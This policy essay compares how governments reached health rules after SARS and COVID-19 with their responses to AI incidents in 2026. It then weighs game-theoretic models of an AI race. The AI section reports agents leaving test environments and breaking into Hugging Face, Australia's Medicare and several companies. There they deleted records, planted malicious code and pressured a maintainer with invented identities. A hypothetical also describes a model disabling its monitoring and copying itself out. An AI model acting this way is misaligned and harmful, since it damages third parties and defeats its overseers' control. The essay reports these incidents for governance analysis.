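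Governments broke both parts of the old bargain. Chinese authorities were slow to confirm that COVID-19 was spreading between people. Other governments did too little when WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and many later imposed travel restrictions. Phelan and Gostin think the pandemic "almost entirely obliterated" the norm against unnecessary restrictions.

In May 2020 the Assembly asked for an independent review. The review panel reported the next year that the Regulations constrained rapid action, and it proposed a new convention on pandemics. In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate one and, according to WHO, set a deadline of May 2024. At the same time, they negotiated amendments to the Regulations, for which sixteen states, some of them acting for whole regions, submitted more than 300 proposals.

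The Assembly adopted a much smaller package on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting, after the talks had nearly collapsed. The main changes were these:

- The Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", a graver kind of international emergency. The event must involve a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, or that threatens to do so.
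- Governments must use the decision chart to assess any cluster of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause.
- Equity and solidarity become principles of the Regulations. Governments undertake to help each other obtain vaccines and medicines, "subject to applicable law and available resources".
- A new financial mechanism will look for money to help poorer countries carry out the rules.
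- A committee of states will meet every two years to encourage compliance, without any power to punish.

The duty to report hardly changed. A government that lacks the information to judge an event now "should" keep WHO informed, where the old wording was "may". If a government refuses WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" tell other states what it knows. Phelan and Gostin point out that governments deliberately avoided the stronger word "shall".

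### Were the amendments a breakthrough?

Fidler thinks they were not. WHO had already described both the 2009 influenza and COVID-19 as pandemics without any special power to do so. Declaring a pandemic emergency gives the Director-General no further authority and imposes no new duties on states. Critics had wanted graded warnings because the Director-General could only declare an emergency or not, but the amendments add no lower level of alert. They also don't require rich countries to provide money or vaccines. Fidler gives governments as much credit for what they kept, including WHO's use of unofficial reports, as for what they added.

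Phelan and Gostin call the amendments the most significant reform since 2005. Gostin sat on the committee that reviewed the proposals, and Phelan advised member states. But they reasonably argue that governments paid too little attention to the formal declaration in early 2020, and that WHO's delay in using the word "pandemic" contributed to their slow response. The higher alert of a "pandemic emergency" might therefore get governments' attention even if it creates no legal duty. They also value the new committee as the first body within the Regulations for encouraging compliance. And because the amendments cover vaccines and medicines, governments have accepted that the Assembly's power to adopt regulations extends to access to them.

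These gains may matter later, but Fidler is right that governments accepted few new binding duties. Phelan and Gostin themselves call the result progress, but not a "paradigm shift". They regret that the amendments do nothing to rebuild trust over travel restrictions and do not require governments to share pathogen samples or genetic sequences.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

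The separate treaty was harder to negotiate. Negotiators missed the 2024 deadline, which the NUS Centre for International Law (2024) attributes to disagreements between developed and developing countries over issues including pathogen sharing, intellectual property and technology transfer. The Assembly gave them another year and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In committee, 124 states voted for it, none against, and 11 abstained (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). According to an article in Think Global Health, it is the first international agreement to include commitments to work towards making medical products in more parts of the world.

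But governments had left one of the hardest questions to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return. Participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO during a pandemic. According to PAHO, the Agreement will open for signature only once the Assembly has adopted the annex. States must then ratify the Agreement, whereas amendments to the Regulations bind them unless they opt out.

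The dispute is mainly about when a company has to commit itself. Once a country has shared a virus, it has little left to bargain with, so many developing countries want users to sign binding contracts before they get access. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states submitted such draft contracts in December 2025. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that strict terms from the earliest stage would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to get pathogens elsewhere.

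By July 2026, the Africa Group and the EU had proposed rival models. Under the Africa Group's proposal, the countries that supplied pathogen materials and raw data would keep control of them, and users would get access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU's proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several forms of access. Both would include binding contracts and have WHO coordinate the laboratories.

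The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year, with a new target of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan's *WHA79* (2026) reports that developing countries continued to insist on contracts signed at the time of access. At the opening of the November session, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other states, warned that countries would not trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

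| Text | Status in late 2026 | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 amendments | In force for most states since 19 September 2025 | Rejected them in July 2025 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted in May 2025, but not open for signature | Ordered its negotiators to stop taking part in January 2025 |
| Annex on pathogens and benefits | Under negotiation, due in May 2027 | Objected in 2026 to a UN declaration that referred to the talks |

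### The reversal in Washington

In 2024 Fidler considered the amendments a success for American diplomacy. They preserved the reporting duties that the United States valued and did not require it to pay for anything. The US delegation spoke in favour of them at the Assembly. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and stop taking part in the negotiations. Under the US notice, the withdrawal would take effect on 22 January 2026.

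The US government rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The US health department (HHS) wrote in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. This is wrong, because WHO's recommendations under the Regulations are still not binding. A few other countries also rejected the amendments (South Centre, 2025).

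Leaving WHO does not automatically release the United States from the 2005 Regulations. Phelan and Gostin find no provision that ends a state's participation when it leaves the organisation, so the unamended text probably still binds the United States. The United States has been arranging its own health agreements with 35 countries. These were due to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Cullinan (2026) reports in *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation* that they were not ready.

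The United States has also opposed non-binding commitments. In September 2026, it and a few other states blocked consensus on a UN declaration about pandemic preparedness. The General Assembly then adopted the declaration by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). Several EU states voted in favour but distanced themselves from the passages on technology transfer and intellectual property, according to Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026).

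### Why the larger shock led to slower results

The comparison depends partly on when we start counting. Governments adopted the 2005 Regulations about 27 months after WHO learned of SARS, and the 2024 amendments almost four and a half years after the outbreak in Wuhan. But the revision that SARS helped to finish had begun in 1995 and took ten years. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement about three and a half years after deciding to negotiate it, although it still lacks its annex.

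Much of the difference therefore comes from how much work had been done before each outbreak. In early 2003 WHO had ten proposals and a plan for negotiating them. By early 2020, reviews of earlier emergencies had mostly recommended better compliance, and governments did not decide to negotiate a treaty until nearly two years later. A narrow proposal could pass quickly. In January 2022 the United States proposed shortening the deadlines for future amendments to take effect and for states to reject them, and the Assembly agreed that May.

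But negotiators have had draft contracts since December 2025 and two detailed models since July 2026, so the lack of a draft cannot explain why the annex is still unfinished. They disagree about who gets vaccines and on what terms, which hardly came up in the negotiations after SARS because there was no SARS vaccine to share. The 2005 Regulations were mainly about information, and a government could report an outbreak without giving up anything it needed for its own citizens. During COVID-19, governments competed for a limited supply of vaccines. A rule that guarantees poorer countries a share of a limited supply requires other countries to accept less, or to accept obligations on their companies.

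COVID-19 also showed governments what to expect in the next pandemic. This removed the shared uncertainty that Whelan, who chaired the earlier talks, thought had helped to unite them. Countries that make vaccines and countries that had waited for them had good reason to expect to be in the same position again, and they now negotiate with that in mind.

The failure to contain COVID-19 probably also made agreement harder. Containing SARS had given governments some confidence that new duties would be worth accepting, but they had no comparable success with COVID-19. The pandemic left poorer countries with a grievance, because they could report an outbreak promptly, suffer travel restrictions and still wait longest for a vaccine.

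Distrust of WHO explains the American position better than it explains the dispute over the annex. Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from WHO in 2020, though Fidler notes that his administration also wanted stronger Regulations that year. The United States supported the amendments in 2024 and rejected the same text in 2025, after a change of government, so domestic politics mattered more than any new evidence about WHO. The countries still arguing over the annex are willing to give WHO a central role. They mostly distrust each other and the companies that would use the pathogens.

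There is less evidence that rivalry between the United States and China was the main cause. Both governments spoke in favour of the 2024 amendments. In the annex talks, China belongs to the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 states that includes India, Brazil and South Africa. The bloc's main disagreement is with the EU and other industrialised countries. If the rivalry had been the main obstacle, the American departure should have made the annex much easier to finish. The rivalry may still have harmed cooperation during the pandemic or made the United States readier to leave WHO, but the record of the negotiations does not show this.

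Governments may also feel little urgency, since delay can be better than agreement for a country that fears a bad bargain. In September 2026, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the Agreement's architects had warned of the dangers of delay. But Ramakrishnan (2026), who covers the talks for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, found that a few delegations at that month's session saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. Negotiators were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part.

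### What the later cases mean for SARS

COVID-19 weakens the claim that economic losses broke the deadlock after SARS, at least if larger losses should lead to faster or stronger agreement. Losses may still get governments to start negotiating. COVID-19 led them to attempt something more ambitious than they had in 2003, which explains some of the delay in reaching agreement. But the losses did not get governments to agree on how to divide the costs of new rules.

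The explanation based on China's reputation also looks weaker. China's delays in 2020 again angered other governments, but they did not adopt a much stricter duty to report. The comparison is imperfect because governments could close an obvious gap after SARS, whereas by 2020 the duty existed and the problem was getting states to obey it. Few governments wanted stricter enforcement, which would have applied to all of them.

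Avian influenza raised fears of a worse pandemic in 2004. Similar fears have not been enough to finish the annex, even though H5N1 is still infecting farm animals and wildlife and a new Ebola outbreak was growing in October 2026. This supports the view that avian influenza helped keep the earlier talks going but could not have produced agreement alone. The later emergencies do not test the role of bioterrorism, because governments did not respond to any of them as a deliberate attack.

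Later emergencies give mixed support to the argument that SARS changed standards of conduct. When governments reopened the Regulations, they kept WHO's right to use unofficial reports, though they could have removed it. Fidler takes this as a sign that COVID-19 had not shaken their acceptance of the core rules. But they may have kept the provision only because it was useful to them. The standard of restraint on travel also held up much less well during the pandemic.

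Of the explanations for the SARS breakthrough, COVID-19 most strongly supports the importance of preparation. SARS arrived when WHO had workable proposals whose burdens most governments could accept. WHO's leaders have since had less success where governments' interests conflict. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators in November 2026 that they did not need "a perfect system for all time". At the same meeting, Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the final stage of the Pandemic Agreement talks, was about to return as a co-chair. She may be able to turn a disputed draft into an agreed one, as Whelan did in 2005, but her delegations must also decide who would get vaccines first, which Whelan's did not have to do.

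## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into computer systems belonging to several companies and at least one government. Nobody died, and the known damage was tiny compared with that of SARS. Two voluntary agreements, a UN call for a global framework and European Commission inquiries followed, but no new binding international rule did.

Most of the models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In most cases, developers or government testers were measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

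### A warning without harm

The year's first alarm came from test results. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it let only selected organisations use it, to secure their own software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found an improvement over earlier models, which it described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as significant in simulated attacks that take many steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

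The US government had shown little interest in international rules before then. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of an American official's speech in February. On 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. His administration followed it with a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems, but kept its terms confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework.

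The order may have been a response to Mythos Preview. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. But by mid-2026 he saw signs that concern about cybersecurity after the model's release was making action on dangerous AI more likely. If the order was a response to the model, a demonstrated ability had some effect on policy before anyone reported harm, though only within one country.

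### What the agents did

An incident could influence governments only once they knew about it, so the order in which the incidents became public matters more than the order in which they happened.

The first incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In May and June, agents in training at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had reached the internet and exchanged messages, although the company had meant to prevent both. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much it mattered. That month, agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

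Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It later added that the agents had also used accounts at four other services. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

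On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had attacked real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. One model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

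Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the cases as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their targets were real. Anyone who relied on the first disclosure therefore had a milder account than the later one.

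AISI itself caused an incident. It had set several models the same hacking challenge 122 times, and on 28 July it discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. It later replayed the scenario, and in October *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

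The Australian public learned of another case only in September. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines had got past repeated access blocks on a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes his assurance that nobody believed "at this stage" that personal information had been accessed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports possible breaches of three other government systems.

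| Incident | Harm | Who bore it | Did it cross a border? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | None; tests showed greater hacking ability | Nobody | No | Anthropic announced it |
| Hugging Face, July | Intruders on dozens of servers; credentials and some private data taken | Hugging Face, and account holders at other services | Unclear | The victim disclosed the attack; OpenAI identified the source five days later |
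| Anthropic's tests, disclosed from 30 July | User data copied, records deleted, malicious software installed | Several companies | Unclear | Anthropic searched its own records |
| AISI's test, July | Attempts to plant malicious code; no lasting harm reported | An open-source project and its maintainer | Unclear | AISI found and disclosed it |
| Medicare, June | Non-public files opened and an internal server altered | Australian government | Yes | OpenAI told the government; Albanese told the public |

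The Medicare breach did less known damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but a foreign company's agent had entered a government system, so Albanese could present it as an international problem. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Other governments had made much the same complaint about China during the SARS outbreak in 2003. Australia may have caused some of the delay itself, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

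Outsiders also depended on the companies for most of what they knew. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, to investigate how its models had behaved. Anthropic signed a similar agreement with METR.

### The responses compared

All four responses came after the incidents, so the incidents could have prompted them. But most of the responses also drew on earlier work.

| Response | Does it bind? | Who stayed out | In preparation before July? | Connection with the incidents |
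|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | No | Every government except the United States | Partly; a voluntary US review framework followed the June order | A clause against unintended hacking |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | The United States, China, Google and Meta, among others | Partly; it builds on earlier summits | Names no incident, but covers "AI control incidents" and internal use of models |
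| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | No | No government has yet accepted any duty under it | The UN had discussed global AI governance for years | Concerns AI risks in general |
| European Commission's inquiries, from October | Yes, under existing EU law | Governments outside the EU | The law dates from 2024 | The incidents are their subject |

### The White House Accord

Six days after news of the Medicare breach, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after Trump's new term for AI. The accord asks developers for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an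 independent board committee in charge of all this.

The Accord's first layer includes a promise that models will not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a similar one by Meta. The clause is the best evidence that the incidents influenced the Accord, since a general agreement on AI safety would not obviously need it.

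But the incidents did not lead the US government to regulate. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and thought that companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) treats the Accord as a way to make self-regulation the official response to a run of safety failures. The Accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The White House has since added some deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

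### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed.

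The signatories promise a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings and offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". These promises have no deadlines, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

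The Paris signatories' promises on reporting are weaker than the duty in the 2005 Regulations to notify WHO within 24 hours. The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. A company that waited three months to disclose a breach would not clearly have broken these promises.

Much of the declaration continues earlier work. It cites the Hiroshima process that the G7 countries began in 2023, the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. Testing and risk management would probably have been on the agenda without the incidents. The incidents relate more closely to the promise that developers must be able to shut down models within their control "including during training and internal use", which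 is when most of the incidents occurred.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. It had accepted a voluntary agreement with its own companies six weeks earlier, so its absence from the signatories suggests that it still objected to international commitments, even non-binding ones. Google and Meta had signed the Accord but not the Paris Call. Australia was not on the published lists either, although it had the clearest grievance of any government.

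Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The incidents had not obviously changed the G20's priorities by early September. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued in North Carolina on 2 September, opens with productivity and industrial growth.

### The UN call and the European inquiries

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can ask for negotiations, but he cannot commit governments to them. The World Health Assembly's requests for new health regulations in 1995 and 2003, by contrast, came from the member states themselves.

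The idea of global AI governance was also well established by then. Chesterman, who had worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that when governments discussed the subject at a UN summit in 2024, they did not want ambitious new institutions and lacked the money for them. The incidents may have made the idea more attractive, but governments have not yet agreed to negotiate.

The European Commission is the only one of these actors that can penalise a company. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

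The Commission could respond quickly to the incidents because it already had the legal powers it needed. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is still unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research means the Commission has no authority over the companies' internal tests. If they are right, EU law has a gap much like the one SARS exposed in the 1969 Regulations.

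## Which AI shocks could lead to an agreement

SARS led to new rules partly because of circumstances that most other health emergencies lacked. Comparing it with those emergencies suggests six conditions under which a shock can produce an agreement. These conditions are only a rough guide for AI, because they are drawn from one success and may not all be necessary.

### Six conditions drawn from SARS

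SARS hurt several rich economies within a few months, which seems to have mattered more than the total cost. An AI shock would probably have to hurt both the United States and China, whose companies do most of the leading AI development, because an agreement that left out either country would miss much of the danger. None of the AI incidents of 2026 cost a powerful state very much.

Governments also need to believe that they cannot protect themselves alone. Rich countries could protect themselves from cholera but not from SARS. Whether a country can protect itself from AI depends on the danger. A government can limit the damage from AI hacking by securing its own networks, but its laws cannot stop a foreign company from building a model nobody can control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025)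 estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

China's silence about SARS in early 2003 gave other governments an obvious problem to fix. Like China then, AI developers learn about dangerous behaviour in their systems before anyone else does. So far they have disclosed some of it themselves, which is better for everyone than a cover-up but less likely to provoke a demand for rules.

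When SARS arrived, WHO already had workable proposals and a plan for negotiating them. Researchers have written several draft treaties on AI, but governments have not agreed to negotiate on any of them.

WHO could also send experts to an outbreak, and most governments saw it as a technical body. The closest equivalents for AI are national safety institutes such as AISI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites AISI's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also notes that China has no official equivalent, although researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work.

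Finally, the remedy has to be less of a burden than the harm. Under the 2005 Regulations, governments mainly had to provide information. A duty to report AI incidents would be a similarly light burden, but a limit on AI development would not. Scher and colleagues propose such a limit and admit that it would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A shock large enough to lead to an agreement on reporting could therefore be far too small to lead to one on limits.

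### Three hypothetical shocks

Three imaginary events show how the conditions might work together:

- An outage: AI agents that maintain software for a large cloud company install a faulty change, and hospitals, banks and airports in twenty countries stop working for three days.
- A near miss: a company discovers that a model in training has disabled its monitoring and tried to copy itself to outside computers. Staff stop it in time and tell nobody.
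- A state attack: one government uses AI agents to shut down part of another's power grid, then denies it.

In the table, a score of 2 means the shock would probably meet the condition, 1 means it would partly meet it, and 0 means it probably would not. These scores are judgments, and other people could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Condition | Outage | Near miss | State attack |
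|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reach several powerful states | 2: the same supplier serves many of them | 0: nobody has lost anything | 1: mainly the victim and its allies |
| No state can protect itself alone | 1: backups and other suppliers help | 2: an uncontrolled model could spread anywhere | 1: defence and retaliation help |
| Somebody exposes concealment | 1: only if the company knew of the fault | 0: the secret holds | 1: the attacker disputes the evidence |
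| A draft exists | 1: researchers' drafts only | 1: researchers' drafts only | 0: the main drafts regulate development, not attacks |
| A trusted body can act and verify | 1: national institutes could investigate | 1: outside evaluators might get access | 0: the evidence belongs to intelligence agencies |
| The remedy costs less than the harm | 2: reporting and testing are cheap | 0: the remedy may be to stop development | 1: states would have to give up a weapon |
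| Total out of 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The totals give every condition equal weight, which the history of SARS does not justify. Still, the outage scores much higher than the other shocks under most reasonable weightings. It would probably lead to rules about incident reports and testing, because these would address what went wrong. It would do less to persuade governments to limit the development of more powerful models. Many governments would treat it as one supplier's failure and buy from another.

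The near miss may reveal the greatest danger of the three, but it can't prompt an agreement if governments never hear of it. If an employee leaked it, the score for concealment would rise from 0 to 2 and the case would start to resemble Guangdong in early 2003, though there would still be no losses to point to. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to be required to report incidents and citizens to be able to report them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well, partly because other agreements already use them.

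An AI attack by one state on another could easily make agreement harder. Fear of disputes over weapons complicated the talks on deliberate release in the health regulations, and an AI attack would start such a dispute immediately. The victim would want to punish the attacker, it would probably build up its own AI weapons, and other governments would take sides.

### Would a disaster slow the race?

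The scores are based on the assumption that governments become more willing to accept rules when they see how much harm AI can do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that governments would keep racing anyway. In the paper's model, two governments compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task that people can. The winner dominates the loser, but a disaster hurts both equally.

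Each government compares what it can expect in two situations:

- If it deploys first, it gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- If its rival deploys first, it gets SπV − (1 − π)D.

Here V is the value of safe AGI, π is the probability that AGI turns out to be safe, D is the loss to each side from a disaster, I is the cost of deploying, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when a government compares being first with being second.

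Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, safe AGI is worth 20, deploying AGI costs 8, and the loser gets nothing. Tan's expressions then give the two middle columns of this table.

| Cost of a disaster to each side | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 0 |
| 200 | −32 | −40 | 0 |

In every row, a government does 8 better by deploying first than by deploying second. When a disaster causes a loss of 100, a government that deploys first expects to lose 12, but it goes ahead because it expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region", and it grows with the size of the disaster. With these numbers, governments start racing once AGI is worth more than 10, however bad a disaster would be. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if AGI is worth at least 35 when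 a disaster causes a loss of 100, or 60 when it causes a loss of 200.

A warning shot could even speed up the race. Many developers believe they are more careful than their rivals, so a government that becomes more afraid of a disaster may also become less willing to let a rival build AGI first. If each government thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 10 to 18 when the harm from a disaster rises from 20 to 100.

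### What the race model assumes

Tan's comparison between first and second place leaves out the last column of the table. He assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating whatever the other side does. If the rival might wait, the best choice depends on the size of the disaster. With a loss of 20, a government gains by deploying even if its rival waits, but with a loss of 100, it does better to wait as long as its rival also waits. So a shock that raised the expected loss from 20 to 100 would turn an unavoidable race into one that both governments would leave if they trusted each other.

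In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes: both sides race, or both hold back. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate it with a table in which each country gets a payoff of 5 if neither races, while a country that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. They chose these numbers, so the table explains their argument but does not test it.

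Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a disaster would have to be. They measure the cost of losing control of AI against the value of winning safely, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a contest where the winner takes everything, and with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

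- If losing control would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser kept 30 per cent of the benefits, a joint pause would become stable at about 0.8 times the value of winning instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing and may bring a moratorium closer, though they concede that competition still dominates. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their evidence of growing fear is mostly open letters, polls and summits, which show concern but not what governments would give up.

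Tan knows of a similar result by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, but thinks it applies only before a race begins. He may be right about the last few weeks before a government deploys AGI, when a rival has no time to respond. His argument is less convincing for a race that lasts years, in which each side can watch the other, slow down and speed up again.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race of this kind between two companies, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each company can pause or resume at any time.

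In this model, companies can keep to a safe pace only if the risk outweighs the extra profit growth they would get from racing together. Permanent all-out racing stops being stable once the risk also outweighs the extra growth that a company gets from its own racing. In one example, these limits are 0.5 and 1 on the model's scale of risk, and between them the companies may either race or hold back.

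Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, restraint may last only if companies reveal their new models quickly enough. This is another reason to worry about a near miss that a company hides. That company would know more about the danger than its rival, and neither could be sure what the other was building.

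The models differ mainly on whether a rival can credibly wait, so verification matters a great deal. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush while both sides were far from deployment. Close to deployment, it could increase that pressure, since a government that saw its rival about to win might release an unsafe system.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to share the prize. In the example where a disaster does damage of 100, giving the loser 30 per cent of the benefits would leave the first to deploy with −16.8 and the second with −15.2, so neither would want to go first. The other is to make developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the model, an extra penalty of 50 in the event of a disaster would have a similar effect, reducing the payoff from going first to −22, compared with −20 for going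 second. Tan's own target is twice the damage to each side, but he admits that nobody could deposit that much against a global catastrophe.

Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to bring in measures that change payoffs. His model is therefore a good argument against relying on fear alone, but it does not rule out a shock leading to an agreement. The 2005 International Health Regulations also changed payoffs, by letting WHO use unofficial reports so that governments gained less from staying silent about outbreaks.

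### How AI differs from disease

No government wanted SARS, but many want the most capable AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this with a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. If the fraction is 0.8, a country that gives up 10 units of capability alone loses 10 units of security. If its rival also gives up 10, it loses only 2. Joint limits therefore reduce a country's security much less than acting alone would, but they still reduce it, whereas no country loses a strategic advantage when a disease disappears.

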